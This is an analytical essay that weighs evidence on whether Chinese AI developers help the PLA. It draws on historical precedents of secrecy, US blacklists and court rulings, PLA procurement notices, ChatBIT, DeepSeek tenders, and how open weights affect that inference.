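The best-known case of someone correctly inferring a weapons program from a lack of publications comes from nuclear physics. Scientists in Germany discovered in late 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and physicists around the world published on fission throughout 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, urged colleagues to withhold results that could help Germany build a bomb, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published. In 1940 American journals began holding back sensitive papers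 under a voluntary system organized by the physicist Gregory Breit.

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium can split spontaneously. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he searched foreign journals in a university library for reactions to the discovery. He found none and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin that April. He was right, although his letter was not the government's only evidence, because Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research in 1941.

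The physicists' silence would have been weak evidence of a large bomb program in 1940, when they were mainly trying to keep their results from Germany and the United States did not yet have one. By 1942 the United States did have a large program, and the silence had lasted and covered everyone who would be needed to build a bomb.

Flyorov's success is memorable partly because people forget those who drew the wrong conclusions from silence. Suppose an analyst follows 200 narrow research fields. In a given year, ten go quiet because the researchers lose interest or join companies, and one goes quiet because of a secret military program. A field that goes quiet then has a 1 in 11 chance, or 9%, of hiding such a program. If the leading researchers also disappear from conferences and staff lists in 90% of the military cases but only 10% of the others, the chance rises to 47% for a field with both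 signs. An analyst who inferred a military program from both signs would still be wrong about half the time.

Silence from AI developers is harder to interpret than silence from physicists was, because AI companies have commercial reasons not to publish improvements to their training methods. A physicist who made a discovery about uranium in 1939 had strong reasons to publish it at once.

The American attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s is a different kind of precedent, because the government was trying to control mathematics that was already public. It treated strong encryption software as a munition that needed an export license. Companies such as Netscape therefore gave foreign customers versions with 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a researcher in France broke one of these keys in eight days. The government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials obtain the keys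 to encrypted calls, but few people wanted it. Supporters of the encryption program PGP exported its source code as a printed book, which the rules did not cover. By 1999 a survey had found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, and the government largely gave up the controls in 2000.

This failure is more relevant to the proposed clearance rule than to the pause. The 1990s policy required millions of users and hundreds of foreign companies to go without something they could easily get, while in 2026 the NSA needs three companies to keep quiet about results that nobody else is known to have. The pause may work for a while, but a permanent rule would have to keep working after a foreign laboratory published the same attack.

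The 1990s controls on encryption served an intelligence purpose but did not hide any new weapon. The NSA reads foreign communications, so it wanted foreigners to use weak encryption.

### When secrecy points to a military program

The purpose of secrecy affects what an outsider can observe.

| Purpose | What goes quiet | What happens to the researchers | What the state receives |
|---|---|---|---|
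| Protect a lead over rivals | Methods and model weights | They stay visible but say less | Possibly nothing |
| Keep talent at home | Often nothing | They publish but can't travel freely | Control over departures |
| Guard the public | Details of a flaw, until others can fix it | They can usually speak after the fix | An early warning |
| Hide a military program | One narrow field, with no end date | They stop publishing or drop out of view | First or exclusive access |

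DeepSeek fits the row on talent much better than the row on a military program. Its researchers kept publishing after the reports about passports, and in September 2025 they described their R1 model in the journal *Nature*. It would be a stronger sign of a military program if a group of them stopped publishing on a militarily useful subject, such as controlling many drones at once, while their colleagues kept publishing on everything else.

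The cryptography pause has more in common with a military program. It affects one narrow field, and the NSA reportedly wants to see the results first. Soghoian understands that outside experts who know the details are "sworn to secrecy". But protecting the public would require much the same steps, since the government has to know about a flaw before it can tell anyone to replace the affected encryption. The NSA also publicly urged the military to replace its encryption. An agency that only wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have had good reason to stay silent.

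Halting research would also be an odd way to gain new attacks. If the NSA wanted to use frontier models for code-breaking, it would want the work to continue under its control, as the small team described by the New York Times would allow. The reported team is therefore better evidence of an interest in code-breaking than the pause is, though such a team could also search for flaws to fix them.

Secrecy can serve defense and offense at the same time. In the 1970s IBM used its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis to strengthen an American encryption standard. By keeping the technique secret, it also preserved the NSA's advantage against other countries' ciphers. Soghoian says of the agency's double role that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots" (Wheatley 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*).

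The pause is strong evidence that the government believes frontier models can produce results of great value to intelligence agencies. It is at most moderate evidence that the NSA is using those results, or plans to use them, to read other countries' communications, which would count as operational support. It is almost no evidence that armies use the models for targeting or weapon control, because a flaw in encryption would cause the same alarm even if no army used language models.

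If the NSA does get its first look, the most useful thing to watch will be how long it knows of a flaw before the public does. A delay of a few months would be consistent with preparing a fix. If the agency knew of a flaw for years while American companies kept using the affected encryption, protecting the public would be a poor explanation for the delay. Outsiders could measure the delay only if the AI companies eventually revealed when they found the flaws, which OpenAI and Anthropic have so far declined to do.

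## How the Chinese state ties AI companies to the military

China's government already gets a first look at software flaws, similar to the one the NSA reportedly wants. Since September 2021, companies have had to report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days. That November, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used free software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. MIIT suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry, according to Chinese press reports.

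The episode fits both the view that Chinese technology companies answer to the state and the view that they act independently. The state claimed a right to the information and punished Alibaba for withholding it, but the company had not thought to tell the state first, and the penalty was mild.

### Military-civil fusion under Xi

Chinese leaders had wanted civilian industry to support the PLA for decades before Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015. In January 2017 the Communist Party created a central commission for it, with Xi as chairman. The policy is meant to move technology both ways between civilian industry and the military, so a shipyard may both supply know-how to the military and receive it.

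Several bodies carry out military-civil fusion. The National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy, MIIT oversees the agency that licenses arms makers, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, decides what the armed forces need. Local governments run industrial zones for companies that serve both military and civilian markets. In 2023 the Party added a Central Science and Technology Commission, whose duties include coordinating military and civilian research. It is unclear from outside how it divides that work with the military-civil fusion commission created in 2017.

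The phrase "military-civil fusion" has faded from official texts. The five-year plan adopted in 2021 largely avoided it, and Xi's report to the 2022 Party congress used "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities" instead. By then the United States was citing fusion as a reason for sanctions and visa bans, so Chinese officials had good reason to drop the phrase while keeping the policy. The phrase's decline is therefore weak evidence that the policy has weakened.

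### The instruments

| Arrangement | What it gives the state | Example involving an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Defense-linked universities | Research and trained staff | Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University, which also does defense research |
| Joint laboratories | Work on a chosen military problem | Baidu and a state defense electronics group, 2018 |
| State investment funds | A shareholder's influence | City funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu in 2025 |
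| Small stakes with special rights | A board seat and a say in some decisions | A state fund took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary |
| Party committees | A channel for instructions and information | Alibaba has one, as most large companies do |
| Intelligence law (2017) | Secret help with intelligence work | Any order would be secret |
| Mobilization law (2010) | Requisition of private property | None, since China has not declared a mobilization under it |

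Only the joint laboratory involves a specific military task. Baidu's partner was an institute of China Electronics Technology Group that builds command systems, and the two planned to apply AI to those systems. The plan is good evidence that Baidu was willing to work on operational support in 2018, but little evidence of whether the military uses today's language models, which Baidu did not yet have.

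The other arrangements have ordinary explanations. Seven universities under MIIT specialize in defense research, but many of their graduates go on to build civilian products such as shopping apps. A connection to Tsinghua is even weaker evidence of military ties, because the university trains a large share of China's AI researchers, including Moonshot's founder. Cities invest in AI companies to attract jobs and tax revenue. The 1% stake was in a business that handled online video and web browsing, where the state's main concern is what people see and read. A Party committee can pass on the Party's wishes, but private companies with three or more Party members are generally expected to have a Party organization, whatever they make.

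The intelligence law requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law". It would clearly cover a request for a chatbot's user data. It less clearly covers an order to build a targeting model, because designing weapons is not intelligence work. The mobilization law could cover more, since it lets the state requisition equipment and facilities, but only after a formal decision to mobilize.

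### American lists and their evidence

The United States keeps two main lists of suspect Chinese companies. The Pentagon's list, required by section 1260H of a 2021 defense law, names "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The Commerce Department's Entity List names organizations that can't receive certain American technology without a license.

| Company | Pentagon list, June 2026 | Entity List | Main allegation |
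|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | Only its Singapore unit Apex, since November 2026 | Affiliation with state bodies |
| SenseTime | Yes | Since 2019 | Affiliation with state bodies; surveillance in Xinjiang |
| Zhipu | No | Since January 2025 | AI research that helps modernize the military |
| iFlytek | No | Since 2019 | Surveillance in Xinjiang |
| DeepSeek | No | Approved in 2025, but not added by June 2026 | Support for military and intelligence operations |
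| Moonshot | No | Not as of June 2026 | None in either list |

SenseTime, known for face recognition, and iFlytek, known for speech recognition, were added to the Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Those listings are evidence of work for the police rather than the PLA. Zhipu's listing is the only one in the table based on a published claim about military AI, and the company said the claim had no factual basis.

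In June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 entities, including Alibaba and Baidu, to its list of Chinese military companies and removed ten, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Congress now requires the Pentagon to publish a reason for listing each company. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the same two reasons for Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime: each is "indirectly affiliated" with the commission that manages state-owned companies, and each contributes to military-civil fusion because it is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The only reason given for Tencent is an indirect affiliation with the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The notice doesn't describe any of these affiliations.

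A few entries are more specific. According to the notice, Geosun, a navigation company, received a military production license, which an ordinary civilian business would have no reason to seek. The entries for Alibaba, Baidu, SenseTime and Tencent mention no license, contract or product.

Alibaba told a Chinese state newspaper that it is neither a military company nor part of any fusion strategy, according to Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026). Space War quotes Baidu as calling the accusations "entirely baseless". Alibaba also says that MIIT is only its regulator. McCarthy (2026), in *Alibaba’s U.S. Blacklisting Remains in Effect*, dismisses this argument because Chinese law would oblige the company to help with intelligence anyway. The Log4Shell episode partly supports Alibaba, since MIIT was disciplining the company as a regulator would. But MIIT also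 oversees the defense industry, so a tie to the ministry could be regulatory or defense-related, and it is unclear from the notice which applies.

The US government has also made more specific accusations. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the PLA act against targets in the United States, partly by giving it customer data. The newspaper could not verify the claim, and Alibaba denied it. According to Digital Today, an American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported Chinese military and intelligence operations and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Active support would be much more informative than use of DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. But an unnamed official's word is only moderate evidence of such support, and the accusation doesn't specify a level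 of use.

Apex's listing concerns chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* that the United States blacklisted the unit over its ties to Megaspeed, which was listed at the same time, and that Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips. Even if Apex did divert them, any Chinese developer short of computing power would want the same chips for civilian models.

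### What the courts found

Three rulings in August 2026 addressed the Pentagon's evidence against other companies on the list. The Pentagon fared worst against WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies. It had relied on a claim that a state-owned aircraft maker held 5.32% of WuXi. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), officials had mistaken the share of one fund's portfolio invested in WuXi for the share of WuXi that the fund owned. The true stake was about 0.001%, worth some $200,000. The evidence of a link to the PLA was a drug study at a military hospital. A European drug company had applied for the study, and a WuXi subsidiary had served as an outside laboratory. Chief Judge James Boasberg blocked the designation while the case continues, but left the Pentagon free to try again with an accurate explanation.

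In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026), writing for the D.C. Circuit, upheld the finding that the drone maker DJI knowingly received state help through the military planning system. The main public evidence was DJI's recognition as a National Enterprise Technology Center, a status that brings tax breaks and subsidies. According to a Chinese news article that the Pentagon cited, there were 1,636 such centers. DJI said that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell had the same status, but the court noted that the record did not establish this.

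The court applied a lenient legal standard, under which evidence is sufficient if a reasonable person might accept it, but an analyst needs to know how well the status separates military suppliers from other companies. Even if 160 of the 1,636 centers supplied the PLA, a center picked at random would have only about a 10% chance of being a supplier. The court sent back the separate finding that DJI "contributes" to China's defense industry because the Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation. The secret evidence may be strong, but outsiders can't give it much weight without seeing it.

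Four days later, Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it. Hesai makes laser sensors for cars. If the Pentagon follows this ruling, errors like the one about WuXi should become rarer and a listing should be a better sign of military use.

Alibaba's own case was unresolved in late November. The company sued in San Jose in June, arguing that the listing had no factual basis and followed no fair process (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). On 26 October the judge stopped the Pentagon from refusing to do business with companies that lobby for Alibaba (Bloomberg, 2026, *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting*), but the listing remains in force. McCarthy thinks the suit is almost certain to fail because courts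 won't second-guess the executive on national security. The WuXi and Hesai rulings make that look overconfident, although neither binds a court in California.

### Why a missing listing reveals little

Diplomacy affects which companies the United States blacklists. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported in June 2026 that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but the administration was holding off to avoid angering Beijing. According to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), the Commerce Department added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none from October 2025 to late June 2026.

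DeepSeek is also missing from the Pentagon's list, although lawmakers had asked for its inclusion, The Wire China reports. That list covers only companies that operate in the United States, so a developer with no American business could work closely with the PLA and still not qualify. Moonshot's absence from both lists is therefore almost no evidence that the PLA doesn't use its models.

### Available to the PLA, or patchy in practice?

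Some people regard every Chinese AI company as available to the military. Their best evidence is the state's power over companies, which goes well beyond the intelligence law. After Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulators in October 2020, the government halted the stock market listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate and later fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. A company that has been through this is unlikely to fight a PLA request in court or in the press, the way Anthropic fought the Pentagon. PLA tenders that specify particular companies' models are further evidence that the military wants those models.

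Others think fusion works much less well than its slogans suggest. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that Americans often mistook the policy's aims for its results. A private company that wants to make military equipment needs security approval and other licenses, and until it has them, secrecy rules can keep it from learning what the PLA wants. Under pricing rules from 1996, the standard profit on military products was 5% of cost, which is unattractive to a software company. Corruption has also been a problem, and in 2023 the PLA's equipment department asked the public to report wrongdoing in purchases going back to 2017. The policy itself is some evidence of friction, since a state that could simply order companies to cooperate would have less need for subsidies, zones and a commission led by its president.

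Much of this evidence comes from hardware and from the years before language models. A PLA office can download an open-weight model from DeepSeek or Moonshot without the licenses, inspections and factory needed for a missile part. The Chinese robot maker Unitree pledged in 2022 not to arm its robots. Two years later, Chinese soldiers displayed a rifle-carrying robot dog that appeared to be a Unitree model, and the company said it did not sell to the PLA. Friction between companies and the military may greatly slow custom work but hardly affect the military's use of products that anyone can get.

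The two camps are partly answering different questions. The first is probably right about a war over Taiwan, when the state could demand almost anything and few companies would refuse. The second better explains peacetime cooperation on custom systems, where money, paperwork and fear of American sanctions all matter. Neither view establishes whether a particular company's engineers are helping the PLA now.

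### Inference from a universal power

If the intelligence law binds every Chinese company, it can't distinguish those that help the PLA from those that don't (its likelihood ratio is 1). Party committees are almost as uninformative among large companies, and so is affiliation with MIIT if it only means regulation. Similarly, Fortune (2026) notes that the fusion policy could in theory justify putting almost any Chinese company with an American presence on the Pentagon's list.

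A company can also gain affiliations through its shareholders. Alibaba reported in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot. Since the Pentagon calls Alibaba a military company, an analyst could describe Moonshot as affiliated with a military company without learning anything about what Moonshot does.

The law can still raise an analyst's starting estimate of military involvement. Compared with a country where companies can safely refuse to help the army, China is more likely to have at least one AI developer helping its military, and much more likely to have all of them helping in a war. But the law raises the estimate equally for DeepSeek and Zhipu. To tell which companies are helping, an analyst needs evidence of conduct that differs between them, such as a military production license, engineers assigned to a PLA unit, or a model trained on military data.

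American law also gives the government sweeping powers. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and surveillance law lets the government secretly compel communications companies to help with foreign intelligence. Few people would conclude from those laws that every American developer works on weapons. John McEntee, a former Trump official who lobbies for Tencent, told Fortune that by the Pentagon's logic Ford and GM should count as American military companies. GM, however, has a subsidiary that builds vehicles for the U.S. Army, and the Pentagon's notice contains no fact that specific about Tencent.

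American developers can negotiate terms, refuse them and sue, and some of the results become public. Outsiders know which uses Anthropic refused because the company went to court, and they have read parts of OpenAI's contract because The Intercept sued to get them. There appears to be no comparable public court record of a Chinese developer's dealings with the PLA. If Moonshot had turned down a military request, it would have strong reasons to keep quiet about it in China, even though the news would help its reputation abroad.

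A count of known ties would therefore make American developers look more involved with their military than Chinese ones, even if their real involvement were the same. The lack of known refusals in China is equally hard to interpret, because it is consistent with every company having agreed, some having quietly refused, or the PLA having downloaded the models without asking.

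## PLA procurement notices and military research papers

The PLA advertises many of its smaller purchases online, and its researchers publish papers and patents about the models they work with. These documents are good evidence that parts of the Chinese military want language models and experiment with them. They rarely show that soldiers use a model, and almost never that its developer helped.

### What each kind of document is worth

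| Document | Good evidence that | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Tender notice | A PLA unit wanted a product and expected to pay for it | Whether anyone delivered it |
| Award notice | A named company or university won the work | Whether the product worked |
| Patent | Someone claims an invention | Whether anyone built it |
| Journal paper | Researchers tried or proposed something | Whether a unit adopted it |
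| Company display | A manufacturer hopes to sell a product | Whether the PLA bought it, and what the AI in it does |

In November 2024, the PLA invited bids for robot dogs that would scout in a group and clear explosives. Reuters could not find out whether anyone had filled the order, according to The Jerusalem Post.

### From notices to numbers

Analysts start by downloading notices in bulk, since the PLA may later take them offline, and then search them for keywords. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used hundreds of Chinese terms, from "neural network" to "swarm". They checked the titles of the matching notices against a second list, had an OpenAI model judge each notice separately, and settled disagreements by hand. The second list includes words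 as broad as "data", "server" and "simulation", and their definition of AI-related work includes virtual reality and data collection, so their totals cover a much wider market than language models.

Translation can change how much military use a notice or paper appears to show. The Chinese word *mubiao* means both "target" and "object", so a request for *mubiao* detection may concern enemy satellites or anything that passes in front of a sensor. An analyst who always translates it as "target" will overestimate how often these documents refer to targeting.

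Analysts also have to remove duplicates, because one project can produce a notice of intent, a tender, a corrected tender and an award. Two American sources describe a PLA request for a cyber range, a network where staff practice attacks and defense. Both quote the terms "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", but one dates the notice to March 2025 and the other to 10 July. These could be two projects or two notices for the same one, so an analyst who counts both may count one project twice.

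Identifying the buyer and the seller is harder. PLA units often appear under five-digit numbers, and many notice titles refer only to "a certain system". Sellers can appear under the names of subsidiaries, and merging these with their parent companies cut the CSET study's list of repeat winners from 439 to 338. The last step is to sort the purchases by level of use, but a title such as "auxiliary decision-support system" is often too vague for that.

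### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024, with 1,560 winners. They examined only the 338 that won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, and they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. That is 27% of all the contracts and nearly half of those that went to repeat winners. Such companies' share of all the contracts is probably higher, since the study did not classify the roughly 1,200 organizations that won only once.

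Among repeat winners, state-owned companies received $242.9 million and companies without reported state ownership received $100.8 million, about a quarter of the total, counting only notices that gave a price. Companies report their own ownership. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, the most of any company without reported state ownership. Its former parent, iFlytek, reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners were iFlytek executives.

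The average priced contract was worth about $256,000, an eighth of what the Pentagon committed to each American developer at signing in 2025. The priced contracts totaled $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. Most of the PLA's spending on AI therefore probably doesn't appear in the public notices. This unseen spending is likely to go disproportionately to state-owned companies, which have traditionally received major weapons contracts without open competition.

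The number of notices rose 20% (the study gives 16%), from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* contains 343 AI contracts from April to November 2020, but the researchers selected them differently, so comparing the two datasets can't show how fast the PLA's purchases grew.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied requests rather than awards, covering more than 9,000 from 2023 and 2024. Many concerned targeting, mostly finding, locating and tracking ships, submarines, satellites and objects on land. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once. The researchers found no requests for major weapons. Most of the projects had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes.

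Universities win some of the work closest to the use of force. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* mentions that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won a contract for a maritime "kill web", a network that connects sensors to weapons. This contract and the requests are strong evidence that the PLA pays for AI to find targets. They are much weaker evidence about frontier developers, because most of the targeting requests are for image recognition, sonar analysis or combining sensor data, tasks that specialized models do better than a chatbot.

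### ChatBIT

ChatBIT, the best-known Chinese military language model, is a question-answering tool based on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. In June 2024, six researchers from three institutions, two of which are under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described how they built it. Reuters made the project widely known that November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

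The researchers built ChatBIT by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 military dialogues. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model's weights and costs far less than training a new model. At 4 bits per parameter, ChatBIT would need 6.5 GB of memory, so a good gaming computer could run it. The model was meant to process intelligence and provide reliable information for operational decisions.

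The testing was limited. The researchers reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they had measured performance. The 90% figure probably comes from Vicuna, another model built on Llama, whose developers claimed in 2023 that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality after GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions. Beating Vicuna would have been a modest achievement by mid-2024. The researchers did not say whether the PLA had put ChatBIT into service, and there appears to be no public record that it did.

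Meta responded that any PLA use of Llama was unauthorized. Its license banned military use, but the ban could not stop the researchers from using a copy they already had. ChatBIT is strong evidence that Chinese military researchers can adapt a foreign model cheaply, but weak evidence that any unit uses one, because the researchers could have published the same paper even if no commander had asked for the tool.

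Other studies suggest that ChatBIT was part of a broader effort. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC’s Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* describes Chinese interest in using AI to combine satellite data, cyber intelligence and intercepted communications. In *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judges it "very likely" that the PLA and China's defense industry have used language models, including foreign ones, to develop intelligence tools. Haver considers it only "likely" that the PLA has bought generative AI for intelligence work. This difference makes sense because researchers describe their adaptations openly in papers and patents, while outsiders usually have to infer purchases.

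### DeepSeek in tenders and on a vehicle

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and let anyone download the weights. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen, Taipei Times (2025) reported. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents calling for DeepSeek over six months, though Reuters could not verify all the tenders behind their study. The PLA's platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, so even 100 such notices in six months would be about one in 45,000.

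The table sorts requests described in McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* and in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which covers an investigation by two U.S. House committees.

| What the PLA asked for | Model named | Level of use |
|---|---|---|
| Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen | Office use |
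| Models to adapt on an office network | Zhipu's GLM | Office use |
| Translation, document writing and flight path analysis | DeepSeek | Operational support |
| Propaganda and "psychological attack" | DeepSeek | Operational support |
| A cyber range | DeepSeek | Training, possibly for operational support |
| Command system for a group of unmanned vehicles | DeepSeek | Weapon control if the vehicles are armed and the model directs them |

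Only the last request might involve weapon control, though unmanned vehicles can also carry supplies or cameras. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

The evidence of actual use is stronger for routine work. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) relays a South China Morning Post report that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek in non-combat roles. According to Cheung and Lau, a senior aircraft designer who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said publicly that his team was already using DeepSeek for research, though he works for a state arms maker rather than the PLA.

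Norinco's P60 is much weaker evidence of military use than it sounds. The state-owned arms maker unveiled the military vehicle in February 2025, and it could reportedly carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometers per hour. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* reports that it was "powered by DeepSeek" and that Communist Party officials promoted it. Neither Norinco nor DeepSeek commented to Reuters, and there appears to be no public test result or record of a PLA unit receiving one.

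The timing also suggests that DeepSeek was a late addition, because Norinco could hardly have designed a vehicle around R1 within a few weeks of the model's release. At 50 kilometers per hour the vehicle covers 14 meters every second, so faster, more specialized software than DeepSeek probably steers it. DeepSeek might interpret spoken orders or plan a route. The display is good evidence that Norinco thought DeepSeek's name would help sell the vehicle, but it does not show that the model controls anything.

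PLA researchers disagree about DeepSeek. Some at the army's artillery and air defense academy warned that the V3 model sometimes produced unstable advice, including "over-aggressive target assignments". The warning suggests that someone had tried the model on a targeting task, at least in a simulation, and it is more credible than praise because the researchers had little to gain from it. But they also reportedly described V3 as more compact than R1, although DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the two have the same number of parameters. Even the technical claims in such papers therefore need checking.

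### What open weights do to the inference

Companies that win PLA contracts involving DeepSeek's models usually don't need DeepSeek's permission. They download the weights, install them on a server and connect the model to the customer's data. Shanxi 100 Trust, one of the biggest winners of these contracts, sells computing hardware built mainly on Huawei chips. Its role is roughly the one Palantir had with Claude, except that Palantir needed an agreement with Anthropic.

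Civilian companies also use models without dealing with their developers. Airbnb told the House committees that it runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States and has neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed an agreement with one. Few people would infer from this that Alibaba works for Airbnb, and an army's use of a model is no better evidence that the developer works for the army.

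Suppose an analyst initially estimates a 20% chance that a developer is helping the PLA. The numbers are illustrative.

| Sign | Seen if the developer helps | Seen if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The PLA runs its open-weight model on an isolated network | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |
| The PLA runs its closed model on an isolated network | 60% | 3% | 20 | 83% |

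Unless the PLA stole a closed model's weights, the developer or a partner must have helped deliver them. An open-weight model can reach the same network without the developer's knowledge. For an open-weight model, the first sign is still nearly conclusive evidence of access, and good evidence of use if staff rely on the model, but it hardly affects an estimate of the developer's role.

The name in a notice may not identify the developer whose work the PLA is using. McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA laboratory that requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on answers from its R1 model. The laboratory probably planned to use a model that Meta had built and DeepSeek had modified, and it could do so without either company knowing.

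A developer's refusal to work with the military is also weak evidence that the military isn't using its model, as Meta's experience shows. DeepSeek's license for the original V3 banned military use "in any way", but it released R1 under the MIT license, a standard open-source license with no such ban. That change is weak evidence that DeepSeek wanted military customers, since many developers use the MIT license because it is short and familiar. A developer that refuses can still deny the PLA custom training, repairs and advice, and one that stops publishing weights can keep later models out of the PLA's reach.

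In one request from May 2026, ordinary downloading looks especially likely. According to IANS, the PLA wanted DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax to run on an internal network without internet access, for developing software and AI agents. A buyer choosing four popular families of downloadable models would write the same request, although the four competing companies could each have a secret arrangement with the PLA. Moonshot was on neither American blacklist in June 2026, and the request shows military interest in its product but is almost no evidence of a tie to the company.

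Evidence that a developer helped a military has to show the developer doing something that a download doesn't require. The State Department has backed the American accusation that DeepSeek helps China's military. It told Reuters that the company had "willingly provided" support, according to BusinessWorld. An official statement is more credible than an anonymous claim, but the department did not describe the support.

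The House committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees concluded from this, with "moderate confidence", that the unit had a line of contact to Zhipu. If they identified the visitors correctly, the visits are better evidence of a tie than any number of notices naming Zhipu's models, because users can download the weights without visiting the company. The visits could still have been about ordinary office software. The chairmen of both committees want tighter restrictions on Chinese models, so they had a reason to emphasize the finding.

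Closed American models can also contribute to military work without their developers' consent. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train domestic systems, a technique called distillation (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, explains that the most valuable material is a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is expensive to develop from scratch.

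Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* reports that Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation analyzed more than 60 of the papers, and that Reuters verified them and added about two dozen cases. One of the papers came from PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare. Verification establishes that the papers exist and describe this work, but not that the resulting systems perform well or that any unit uses them. Nobody would conclude from the papers that Anthropic works for the PLA, and the same caution should apply to DeepSeek when its model appears in a tender.

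### Which findings survive the errors

Most of the objections to these sources do not undermine the evidence that the PLA is interested in language models. A tender shows only what a unit wants, but that is enough to establish interest. The requests are also detailed enough to be hard to dismiss as slogans, since a unit that specifies an isolated network has thought about where it would run the model.

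CSET, Reuters, Jamestown and the House committees all rely on PLA procurement records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They can confirm that the notices exist, but they would all miss the same unpublished purchases. The aircraft designer's statement and the South China Morning Post report are more useful as confirmation because they don't depend on those records.

Performance claims do not hold up well under scrutiny. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours. That is more than 200 scenarios a second, so ordinary simulation software probably did most of the assessment. The researchers had an obvious reason to credit DeepSeek, the most talked-about model in China.

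Sellers also have an incentive to name popular models, which makes counts of model names unreliable. After R1's release, Chinese hospitals, carmakers and local governments rushed to announce that they were using DeepSeek, and a reseller could make an ordinary server sound more advanced by adding the name to its bid. In February 2026 the PLA banned one seller, 100 Trust, from military procurement for a year for submitting false bidding documents. The preference for DeepSeek over Qwen in the 2025 tenders may therefore reflect fashion as much as military judgment.

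The lack of public notices seeking language models for targeting is weak evidence that the PLA doesn't use them this way, because the PLA doesn't publish its classified purchases and targeting systems are among the most likely to be classified. Yet it has published surprisingly specific requests for anti-satellite tracking and deepfakes, so its secrecy is not complete. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA published these requests partly to attract companies outside the traditional defense industry.

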